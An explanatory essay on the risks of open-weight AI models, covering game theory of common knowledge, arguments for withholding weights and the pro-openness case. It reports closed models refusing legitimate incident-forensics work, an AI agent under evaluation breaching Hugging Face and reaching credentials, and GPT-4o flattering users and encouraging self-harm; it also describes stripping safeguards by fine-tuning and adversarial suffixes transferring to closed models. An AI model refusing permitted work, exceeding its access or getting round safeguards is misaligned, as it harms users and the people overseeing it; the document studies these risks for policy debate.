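# Building common knowledge between AI safety and capabilities researchers about the risks of open-weight models

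## Open weights, the two groups of researchers, and what common knowledge is

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta in the United States, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Mistral in France have released models this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence by experts from many countries, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the models that companies keep private.

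Researchers disagree about how long developers should keep publishing model weights. Many safety researchers expect that, at some level of capability, a published model will seriously help people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that nobody will be able to take it back. Many capabilities researchers think the danger is overstated or that the benefits of open release outweigh it. The dispute is harder to settle because a developer that holds back alone may lose its users to one that doesn't. A developer's decision therefore depends on both its own view of the risk and what it believes other developers think. Philosophers and game theorists study such beliefs about other people's beliefs under the name of common knowledge.

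### What a developer releases

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them step by step so that the model predicts better. Whatever the model has learned is stored in their final values. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the file of weights can copy it for almost nothing.

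Not everyone who has the file can run it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for any home computer to hold. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving or retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill. They expect the risk of misuse of frontier models (those about as capable as the best in existence) to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

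Most people never handle a model's weights, which stay on the developer's servers. They use an app or software that sends requests to those servers through a programming interface (API). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks models by how much access outsiders have, starting with models they cannot use, such as Google's Flamingo. The next levels are access through a single app (Midjourney v7), access through an API (Anthropic's Claude 4), and access through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data (OpenAI's GPT-5). All of these count as closed. Models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, are more open. At the last two levels, developers also publish the training data and code, first with some restrictions on use (BLOOM) and then with none.

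Only that last level is open source in the usual sense, although companies and journalists apply the phrase to almost any model that can be downloaded. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models do not meet the definition because their licence restricts use and Meta does not publish the training code. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the definition "terrible" because it lets a developer keep the training data secret.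 He argued that the training data is the source code for a neural network.

An auditor needs the training data and code to trace where a model picked up a bias, and the Open Source Initiative faults open-weight releases for leaving them out. But someone who wants to use a model for crime needs only the weights, and a licence clause will not stop them. The debate about dangerous releases is therefore mostly about weights.

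### Safeguards in the model and around it

A company that serves its own model can build some safeguards into the weights and put others around the model while it runs. For the first kind, the developer may remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to decline harmful requests, and then train it again on examples of the tricks that got past its refusals. The safeguards around the model, which the company can change overnight, are filters on requests and answers, logs that flag suspicious use, identity checks on customers, and staff who close accounts.

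A downloader gets the weights and whatever the developer trained into them, but the logs, identity checks and account closures stay on the developer's servers. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that anyone who has the model can trivially disable it. Removing a trained-in safeguard takes some work, because the downloader has to retrain the model or alter its weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them burdensome. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's refusals.

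Closed models can also be tampered with. Several of the tampering experiments that Casper and colleagues cite used closed developers' fine-tuning services. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, however, the provider of such a service can monitor how customers use it and shut it off.

It can also withdraw a bad model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes open weights as having "no undo button". Hosting sites can take down a model's page, which deters casual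 users but doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### Safety researchers and capabilities researchers

Safety researchers mainly work to understand or reduce the harm AI could do. Some test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Others build safeguards, draft the rules by which a company decides what to release, or work on interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model to find out how it reaches its answers. Capabilities researchers mainly work to make models better at skills such as mathematics or programming, cheaper to run, and able to do longer tasks without help.

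The labels describe researchers' jobs and are a poor guide to their motives. A capabilities researcher may favour open release because a clinic can then run a model without sending patient records to another company, or because a small team can adapt it to a language that large firms neglect. Safety researchers who would withhold a particular model often accept both points. Much work belongs to both fields. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more useful and is also a standard way to teach it to refuse harmful requests.

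The split between safety and capabilities researchers does not match the split between closed and open companies. Some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to a model's parameters, which an API does not give, and researchers outside the large companies get that access from open releases. DeepSeek R1, for instance, allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Casper and 21 co-authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, and Hugging Face, the main site on which developers share open models. Tse and colleagues include staff of both Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases the weights of its large models.

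The leading laboratories employ both safety and capabilities researchers, so one can't reliably infer a researcher's opinion of open weights from their employer. Anthropic keeps its weights closed and competes at the frontier, and in 2025 its staff began examining the internals of its models as part of safety assessments. OpenAI's staff tried to make gpt-oss dangerous through adversarial fine-tuning, and reported that the fine-tuned versions stayed below the company's threshold for high capability.

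The two groups disagree about models at or near the frontier. Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. For models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

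A group has mutual knowledge of a fact when every member knows it. Mutual knowledge can be of surprisingly little use for coordination. *Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) illustrates this with a classroom game from the philosopher Daniel Greco. Each student writes down the name of a US state without communicating with the others. Each wins ten dollars if they all write the same name and it is not the state they are in. If the professor first tells the class that she grew up in Maine, the students have an obvious answer. If she instead whispers it to each student separately, adding that she is telling nobody else, every student still knows where she grew up, but none can count on the others to write "Maine" because each has no reason to think the others know.

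The professor could also tell each student that she has told everyone about Maine, but that only this student knows she has told everyone. Each student would then know that everyone knows, but would believe that the others all think they are the only one who knows. Adding another layer only moves the problem up a level. According to *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020), a study built around a coordination game, no finite number of layers is enough for safe coordination. Common knowledge in the strict sense therefore means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

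The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), a book about how conventions such as word meanings stay stable in a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes his account as starting from a public state of affairs, such as an announcement in a full room. Everyone has reason to believe that the announcement happened. The announcement also gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it happened, and it indicates the fact in question. If the people in the room share background information and standards of reasoning, and know that they do, every further layer follows from these conditions. The layers are endless, but they consist of reasons to believe, so people don't have to think them all through.

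Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", because the conditions don't guarantee that the shared belief is true. The two groups of researchers could form a mistaken common belief that an open-weight model is dangerous, or that it is harmless.

The economist Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defined common knowledge mathematically and proved that people with the same prior beliefs cannot have common knowledge of differing probability estimates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first mathematical treatment was a 1967 technical report by Morris Friedell, which also came before Lewis's book. Aumann's everyday example is two people who are both present at an event and see each other there. Formally, he lists the possible states of the world and, for each person, groups into sets the states that person cannot tell apart. A person knows something if it holds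 in every state of the set they are in. It is common knowledge if it also holds in every state reachable by stepping from set to overlapping set, alternating between the two people.

Four states that Aumann uses for a related point can show how two people might both know something without both knowing that the other knows it. Suppose a certain model is dangerous in states *a*, *b* and *c* and harmless in *d*. Ann cannot tell *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*. Ben cannot tell *a*, *b* and *c* apart but would recognise *d*. The true state is *a*. Ann thinks it is *a* or *b*, so she knows that the model is dangerous. Ben thinks it is *a*, *b* or *c*, so he knows it too. But Ben cannot rule out *c*, and in *c* Ann would be unable to rule out *d*, so Ben does not know that Ann knows.

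### A game with two developers

The following game is illustrative, and its payoffs are invented. Two developers each have a frontier model whose weights would significantly help attackers. Each decides whether to release the weights or hold them back, without knowing the other's decision. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both release, the harm is greater and neither gains an advantage, so each gets 2. If only one releases, it gains users but bears part of the harm, so it gets 3. The other loses users and still suffers the harm, so it gets 0.

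| Payoffs (A, B) | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both prefer the outcome in which both hold back, and neither would leave it alone, since 4 is more than 3. Yet if both expect release, neither would leave that outcome alone either, since 2 is more than 0. Everything depends on what A expects of B. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will hold back. Then A can expect

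- from holding back: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- from releasing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

A does better by holding back when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for B. At even odds, A expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from releasing, so it releases, even though it would much prefer that both hold back.

Suppose both developers have privately concluded that the weights are dangerous, and that a developer which had not concluded this would release them. If A thinks it only 60 per cent likely that B has reached the same conclusion, A can put the chance that B holds back at no more than 60 per cent. That is below the two thirds A needs to hold back itself, so A releases. Now suppose A is certain that B sees the danger, but thinks it only 60 per cent likely that B is confident that A sees it. Without that confidence B would release, for the same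 reason A did in the first case. A therefore releases again, even though both developers know the weights are dangerous and A knows that B knows.

With more than two parties, it also matters who talks to whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by the political scientist Michael Chwe in which four people will each join a revolt if at least three people, including themselves, take part. In one version, the four are arranged in a square, and each knows how willing their two neighbours are but not the person opposite. All four are willing, so each knows of three willing people, including themselves. But none of them can be sure that a neighbour also knows of three, so all four stay at home. If instead three of the four all talk to one another, and know that they do, those three revolt. They have common knowledge of their willingness without any public announcement.

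Common knowledge helps developers who already want the same outcome but doubt each other. The two-developer game describes such developers, because it assumes that a developer whose rival holds back does best by holding back too. If the payoff for releasing alone rises from 3 to 5, releasing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* from holding back whatever the probability *p* that the rival holds back. Each developer then releases regardless of what it believes about the other, and only an outside penalty or enforceable agreement could change that. David Hume's two farmers are in a similar position. Each needs the other's help at harvest, but the one whose corn ripens first would gain nothing by returning the favour, and because both can see this, neither helps. A capabilities researcher may also reject the game's payoffs altogether, believing that the model is not dangerous and that the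 world is better off when both developers release.

### The weaker sense

Strict common knowledge is hard to attain. *Common knowledge revisited*, a paper on the concept's uses in computer science and elsewhere, describes the paradox that coordinated action requires common knowledge, yet nobody can attain it in practical settings. One of the two solutions it discusses is to settle for imperfect coordination. Other writers object that common knowledge requires an infinite stack of beliefs, which finite minds cannot hold. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (2025) answers them by defending Lewis's version as an account of what makes information public. Lederman replies that people can hold infinitely many beliefs. He believes, for example, for every number above zero, that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly that many times. In practice, however, people do struggle with long chains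 of nested attitudes. In experiments he cites, they did essentially no better than chance at remembering statements with six nested attitudes.

Lederman distinguishes the strict notion from a looser one, which he calls public information and many other authors also call common knowledge. His example comes from the philosopher Jane Heal. Two people are dining when a loud quarrel breaks out at the next table, and they catch each other's eye and grimace. The quarrel is in the open between them. Later one of them drops a piece of potato and tries to retrieve it unnoticed. The other sees this but politely pretends not to. Both know about the potato, but it is not in the open between them.

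Most writers who want common knowledge about open-weight models roughly mean a shared understanding of the risks that people on both sides have acknowledged in public, where the others could hear them. From here on, "common knowledge" has this weaker sense, and "strict common knowledge" means the endless series of Lewis and Aumann. The weaker sense can be enough for the two developers. Each only has to think the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back, and a public commitment that both find credible could raise their estimates that far.

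## The case for withholding the weights of dangerous models

The case for withholding weights covers only models that pass some level of danger. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, gave the first full statement of it. They wrote that some very capable models "will be too risky to open-source, at least initially", and thought these models might become safe to publish once society had better defences. By "open-source" they mean that anyone can download the weights. The argument has five premises:

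1. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them.
2. Anyone who downloads the weights can change the model, including its safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor what people do with their own copies.
4. Some models will be able to help attackers cause extreme harm.
5. Attackers will be able to use such a model before defenders can repair the weaknesses it exposes.

If all five premises hold for a model, its developer should keep the weights private until the defences exist. The premises about recall, modification and monitoring are facts about current technology. Most of the dispute is about the other two, extreme harm and the attackers' head start, which are predictions.

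### What a developer loses by publishing

Developers can neither recall an open-weight model nor reliably repair it. The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model works only if the people who built products on it install it. When many products are built on a few open models, the same flaw can cause failures in all of them. People often neglect updates to ordinary software too, but those updates usually protect the person who installs them. Seger and colleagues observe that a safety update to a model often removes an ability, which gives both attackers and people who use an image generator to make nude art a reason to keep the old version.

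Seger and colleagues write that someone who downloads a model can misuse it by switching off its filters or by fine-tuning it. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could switch off its filters by deleting a single line of code. Fine-tuning can give a model new dangerous abilities as well as undo its safeguards. It takes suitable data, computing power and roughly the knowledge taught in a graduate machine learning course. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

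Attackers can also study published weights for weaknesses. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that, when added to the end of a harmful request, made the models obey it. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private. Publishing one model's weights can therefore make other companies' closed models easier to attack.

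Nobody monitors downloaded copies of a model, so its developer may never learn of misuse and has little evidence to guide its next release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and Petropoulos, who helped write *Beyond the binary*, say that without substantial progress on standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

Cost limits how many people can do these things, although running a model is far cheaper than training one. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, and that anyone could run it on rented chips for about $4 an hour. Today's largest open-weight models need much more hardware than Llama 2 did. But an attacker may not need to run a model for long, since finding a single serious flaw in a power grid's software could be enough.

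The technology could change. For instance, if developers found safeguards that survived retraining, downloaders could no longer change a model at will. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes such safeguards as immature.

### Why the software precedent may not hold

Anyone who wants developers to withhold AI models has to explain why openness would not make those models more secure, as it usually has with software. Many programmers regard publishing code as a professional duty, and experience supports them. Open-source software underlies much of the internet, and it has usually become more secure because outsiders find flaws and help fix them.

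Seger and colleagues take their explanation from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The balance depends on several things:

- whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway
- how well each side can absorb and apply it
- how many extra people will work on defences once it is public
- whether an effective fix exists
- how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it

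Ordinary software does well on this list. Attackers can often find a flaw without seeing the code, so publishing the code helps them little. A patch is usually easy to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches most users through automatic updates.

Seger and colleagues expect publishing the weights of very capable models to help attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain knowledge and freedom they could not easily get otherwise. Defenders may struggle to find the cause of a fault, because nobody fully understands how these models work inside. Even when they find it, the fix is often partial. For example, a model may be unable to tell its user's instructions from instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, and a short patch can't fix that. Countering some misuse requires changing institutions outside the model, which takes even longer.

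They call this conclusion tentative and say that the balance will vary with the model and its uses. The conclusion is also only that publishing a model favours attackers more than publishing software does, so a particular model could still help defenders more than attackers overall.

They are less clear about when the danger will arrive. In a footnote they say they do not claim existing models are too risky, and they make no prediction about the next generation. Elsewhere they call it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to cause extreme harm, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. The two statements are compatible if the second is only advice on how to prepare. But a developer deciding in 2023 whether to publish its next model would have drawn a different lesson from each.

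### Alternatives to release

Seger and colleagues want to keep the benefits of open release, and much of their paper is about getting them by other means. They discuss three in turn: outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI.

One proposal for scrutinising a model without first publishing its weights is for the developer to release progressively larger versions through an API and watch how people use each one. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between versions, that is a warning against publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards. Auditors and academics could use a research API that gives them more freedom to fine-tune and inspect the model, or download the model under an agreement once the developer had vetted them. Members of the public could earn rewards for reporting dangerous behaviour by the model. An early OpenAI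 trial of such rewards drew more than 1,500 submissions, though OpenAI said they revealed little that its own testers had not already noticed.

Outside programmers could still create new applications by building add-ons that the developer or an auditor reviews before launch. The developer could give individually marked copies to partners who need the weights, so that a leak could be traced. Seger and colleagues argue that publishing weights gives programmers more influence but does little for everyone else. To broaden control, they propose citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards and government regulation. They also note that people can benefit from a system without running it. For example, a laboratory could withhold a drug-discovery model that might also design poisons, and still make the resulting medicines available to all.

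These substitutes have drawbacks, several of which the paper concedes. A developer that releases in stages may lose customers to one that doesn't, as in the two-developer game. A company that chooses its own auditors can choose lenient ones, and one that decides what access researchers get can steer what they study. Vetted downloads can leak. Meta restricted the first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but its weights were on the public internet a week later. Seger and colleagues want an independent body to decide who gets access, and governments to enforce risk assessments where the stakes are high enough.

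### Amodei's position

On 27 July 2026 Anthropic published *Our position on open-weights models*, a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. At the time, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of technology companies had signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the letter to the shock of Kimi K3's debut. Some people accused Anthropic, which had not signed the letter, of wanting a ban.

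Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks banning American businesses from using open-weights models would address neither of the dangers that worry him. His greater worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. Such a government might train its most dangerous model in secret and never release it. His second worry is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk of these harms because developers can hardly apply guardrails, monitor use or withdraw the model. But a ban on use by American businesses would not stop terrorists,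 who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate businesses.

He asks instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on the answers of a rival's model), and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The first two measures are mainly aimed at the Chinese government. He says that whether open models pose more risk "should emerge from testing".

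The statement does not specify what happens to a model that fails. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared AI models to aircraft. He proposed that outside testers examine each model for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and that the government be able to block or reverse its release. Of these two powers, only blocking would work for an open-weight model.

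An open-weight model and a closed model with the same dangerous ability can get different results on the same test. The closed model might pass because its provider filters requests and closes suspicious accounts. The open model would have to pass without those protections, and after a tester had tried to retrain it. A neutral rule could therefore block the release of some open models while allowing equally capable closed ones. Supporters of withholding would call this the correct outcome because the two kinds of model pose different risks to the public.

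Amodei disputes the industry letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defenders would need years to respond even in the best case, as they did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines. He presents this as a worry that tests should settle.

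### Defences that assume attackers lack the weights

Six months before that statement, Amodei had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of nearly 20,000 words on the dangers of powerful AI and how to survive them. In a February 2026 forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, Andrew Dickson complained that the essay never mentions open models. He argued that this omission undermines most of its proposals.

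Dickson examined three of Anthropic's defences, all of which work only while attackers lack the weights. Anthropic trains its model Claude to follow a written set of principles, runs separate programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons, and can refuse to serve dangerous customers. Dickson expected attackers to have models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and thought that close enough to be dangerous. Defences outside the model, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA, do not depend on withholding the weights, because they work the same way whichever model an attacker uses.

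Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had answered a similar complaint from Dickson about the forecast. Kokotajlo thought a small laboratory might publish a dangerous model in 2028, but that by then governments and companies would have "an army of superintelligences". He thought these would probably find any terrorists using the model, and could limit the damage if they did not. Dickson objects that this amounts to worldwide surveillance within about two years, which the forecast never describes and no country could impose alone. He adds that models can already give some early help with biological weapons, while the protective superintelligences do not exist.

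Dickson does not conclude that governments should restrict open models now. He considers them one of the few checks on the power of the leading AI companies, and says he knows of no workable plan for dealing with the risks of open models. Amodei's July proposal to test models before release may be one. It still relies on attackers lacking dangerous weights, but it offers a way to keep those weights from them. It fails if even one capable developer publishes without testing, so Amodei says testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because the Chinese government would also be in danger.

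### Faster AI development

Another argument for withholding weights is that if open release speeds up AI development, researchers will have less time to learn how to control very capable systems before someone builds them. The concern is that such systems could act against people's wishes and that people would be unable to stop them. This argument applies even if nobody misuses the released models.

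Open release could speed up development. It lets many more people experiment with good models, and large companies can use what they discover. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that closed developers frequently adopt techniques from open-weight models. Seger and colleagues credit open-source programmers, who had to keep costs down, with advances in cheap fine-tuning, and add that open models train people who may later work at the frontier. More products may also attract more investment. This argument, unlike the one from misuse, counts against publishing even a model that is harmless in itself. Amodei does not make it in his July statement, and it would be hard to reconcile with calling harmless open models a public good.

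Releasing a model's weights may do little to help rivals advance the frontier. Seger and colleagues expected advances to come almost entirely from the leading laboratories, because few others could afford the computing power, data and staff. Training a leading model then cost between $10 million and $100 million in computing alone, and they cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion in the years ahead. A rival would also want to know the data and the sequence of training steps that produced the model, which the weights don't reveal.

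Defenders of open release reply that it also spreads alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Much of this research examines finished models, which a release provides, while capabilities research is more often about how to train better ones. Open weights may therefore help safety more than capabilities.

In 2023 Seger and colleagues accepted this reply only in part. They thought an API was enough for many tests of a model's behaviour. They agreed that interpretability researchers need nearly full access, but said their methods did not yet work on the largest models. That last claim now looks outdated, since Anthropic's staff began using such methods in safety assessments in 2025. Outside researchers could now do more with a frontier model's weights than Seger and colleagues suggested, if they can afford to run the model.

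Alignment research is of limited help if the people running a model ignore it. Dickson points out that many groups will run powerful open models, and that some will take few or no measures to keep them under control. This is a stronger reason to withhold weights than the speed of progress, because it doesn't depend on an uncertain estimate of how much faster the field would move. It supports withholding only the weights of models capable enough to escape control.

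### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a free model of similar quality could take its customers. Critics accuse it of seeking regulatory capture, that is, of shaping its industry's rules to its own advantage. When Anthropic warned of an AI-powered cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", as Fortune reported. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Anthropic can afford the staff to comply with complex rules while a ten-person start-up cannot, and that suppressing open models would force businesses to buy access from companies like Anthropic.

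In the July statement, Amodei agreed that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal". In a longer answer on X on 15 August, he said that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He cited SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported and that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also said the tests Anthropic wants would be lighter for models behind the frontier. Anthropic's June framework (Anthropic, 2026) covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

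These exemptions address the concern about the ten-person start-up well. They are less help to a large company that publishes its weights, which would face the tests but couldn't rely on filters and account closures to pass them. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer with modest revenue and spending could also publish a dangerous model without testing it, although the July statement calls for tests of every sufficiently capable model. Broader exemptions for small competitors would increase that risk.

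A commercial motive is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it doesn't make them false. Seger and her co-authors, most of them at universities and nonprofit institutes, made much the same case in 2023, and also warned that companies might use safety "as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage". A company's business also doesn't reliably predict its position. Google and OpenAI depend on closed models too, yet both signed the industry letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.AI, which normally publishes its weights, delayed those of GLM-5.3 and gave safety as a reason. Nvidia, which led the letter, has a commercial motive of its own, since it sells the chips that open models run on.

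Some critics would object even if they trusted Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". Sacks expects a testing agency to create long queues and hold back American companies while Chinese companies carry on. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because better models require more computing power. Publishing weights would shift some of that power to whoever owns the most chips. Amodei would rather limit the frontier companies through institutions such as courts and regulators, with rules that "leave room for open-weights models".

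## The case that open weights make AI safer

Supporters of open weights mostly accept that nobody can recall a published model, stop others from changing it or monitor how they use it. The companies that signed Nvidia's July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, acknowledge "real and distinct risks" of this kind but argue that the public is still safer with open models. A security team can rely on an open model because no supplier can switch it off, and researchers can examine its internals without asking the developer.

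### From the Mozilla statement to the industry letter

Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* made an early version of this case. Its 1,821 signers included Schneier, LeCun, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng, and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. They agreed that criminals could abuse open models, but wrote that the same was true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They feared that hasty regulation would concentrate power. They also said they disagreed about how developers should release open models, so a signer could consistently want a particular model withheld.

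Companies rather than individuals signed the 2026 letter, and much of it is about economics. They argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, push prices down, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On safety, they make four claims:

- Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
- Outsiders who can examine a model will find its flaws and develop safeguards.
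- Relying on a few closed models leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers.
- Closed models can themselves be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

The signers ask the US government to fund computing power and shared testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal research technique, though they accept that some uses are unlawful. Like Amodei, they favour rigorous testing, but he wants tests before release, while they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The two positions are close if a failed test counts as demonstrating harm. But if the harm must happen first, the protections would come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

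Twenty-five organisations signed at first, and most of them had a commercial reason to.

| First signers | Interest in open weights |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, Dell Technologies | Sell the chips and servers that models run on |
| Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Have published model weights or set out to |
| IBM, Microsoft | Sell cloud computing and business software that work with many developers' models |
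| Hugging Face, Arena | Host or compare models |
| Box, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Use AI models in their products or operations |
| CrowdStrike | Sells computer security |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Invest in start-ups |
| American Innovators Network, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla | Represent start-ups or support open-source software |

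Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 3 August, the copy of Nvidia's letter on Microsoft's website listed more than 270 signers, including EleutherAI and Goodfire, which both do interpretability research.

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubted that the companies were acting on principle. Nvidia gains customers when more organisations run their own models, which matters more as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend less on its chips. Replit, which builds a programming service on other companies' models, wants them to be cheap. OpenAI's reasons are less obvious, since it mostly sells closed models, but Forlini suggested that it feared a government deciding which models a company may offer.

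These motives, like Anthropic's, don't settle whether the claims are true, but they limit what can be learned from a signature. The letter makes requests of policymakers and doesn't commit signers to publishing anything, so OpenAI could sign it and still keep its best models closed. A rival would therefore learn little from OpenAI's signature about whether OpenAI would release a dangerous model's weights.

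### The Hugging Face incident

The supporters' main example is a cyberattack on Hugging Face that same month. Between 9 and 13 July, an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its investigators then tried to find out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted AI models to reconstruct the sequence, identify which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

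The investigators first sent the material to leading closed models through APIs. It contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on their own servers. They said their AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had caused the breach while it was evaluating them.

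Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, described how open models help defenders in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*: "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, adds that a ban on Chinese models would have left the company with only the American models that had failed it. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but thinks policymakers should compare models by their performance in real security work as well as their origin.

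*When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) went further. A closed model had launched the attack, other closed models had refused to help the defenders, and an open one had helped them. Ng thinks models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts. But he compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend more on who uses it than on how it was made, and he would rather promote responsible use than try to make models safe. This approach is harder to apply to open weights than to hammers. Police can often find out who used a hammer, but a model's developer cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, and an attacker may be in another country.

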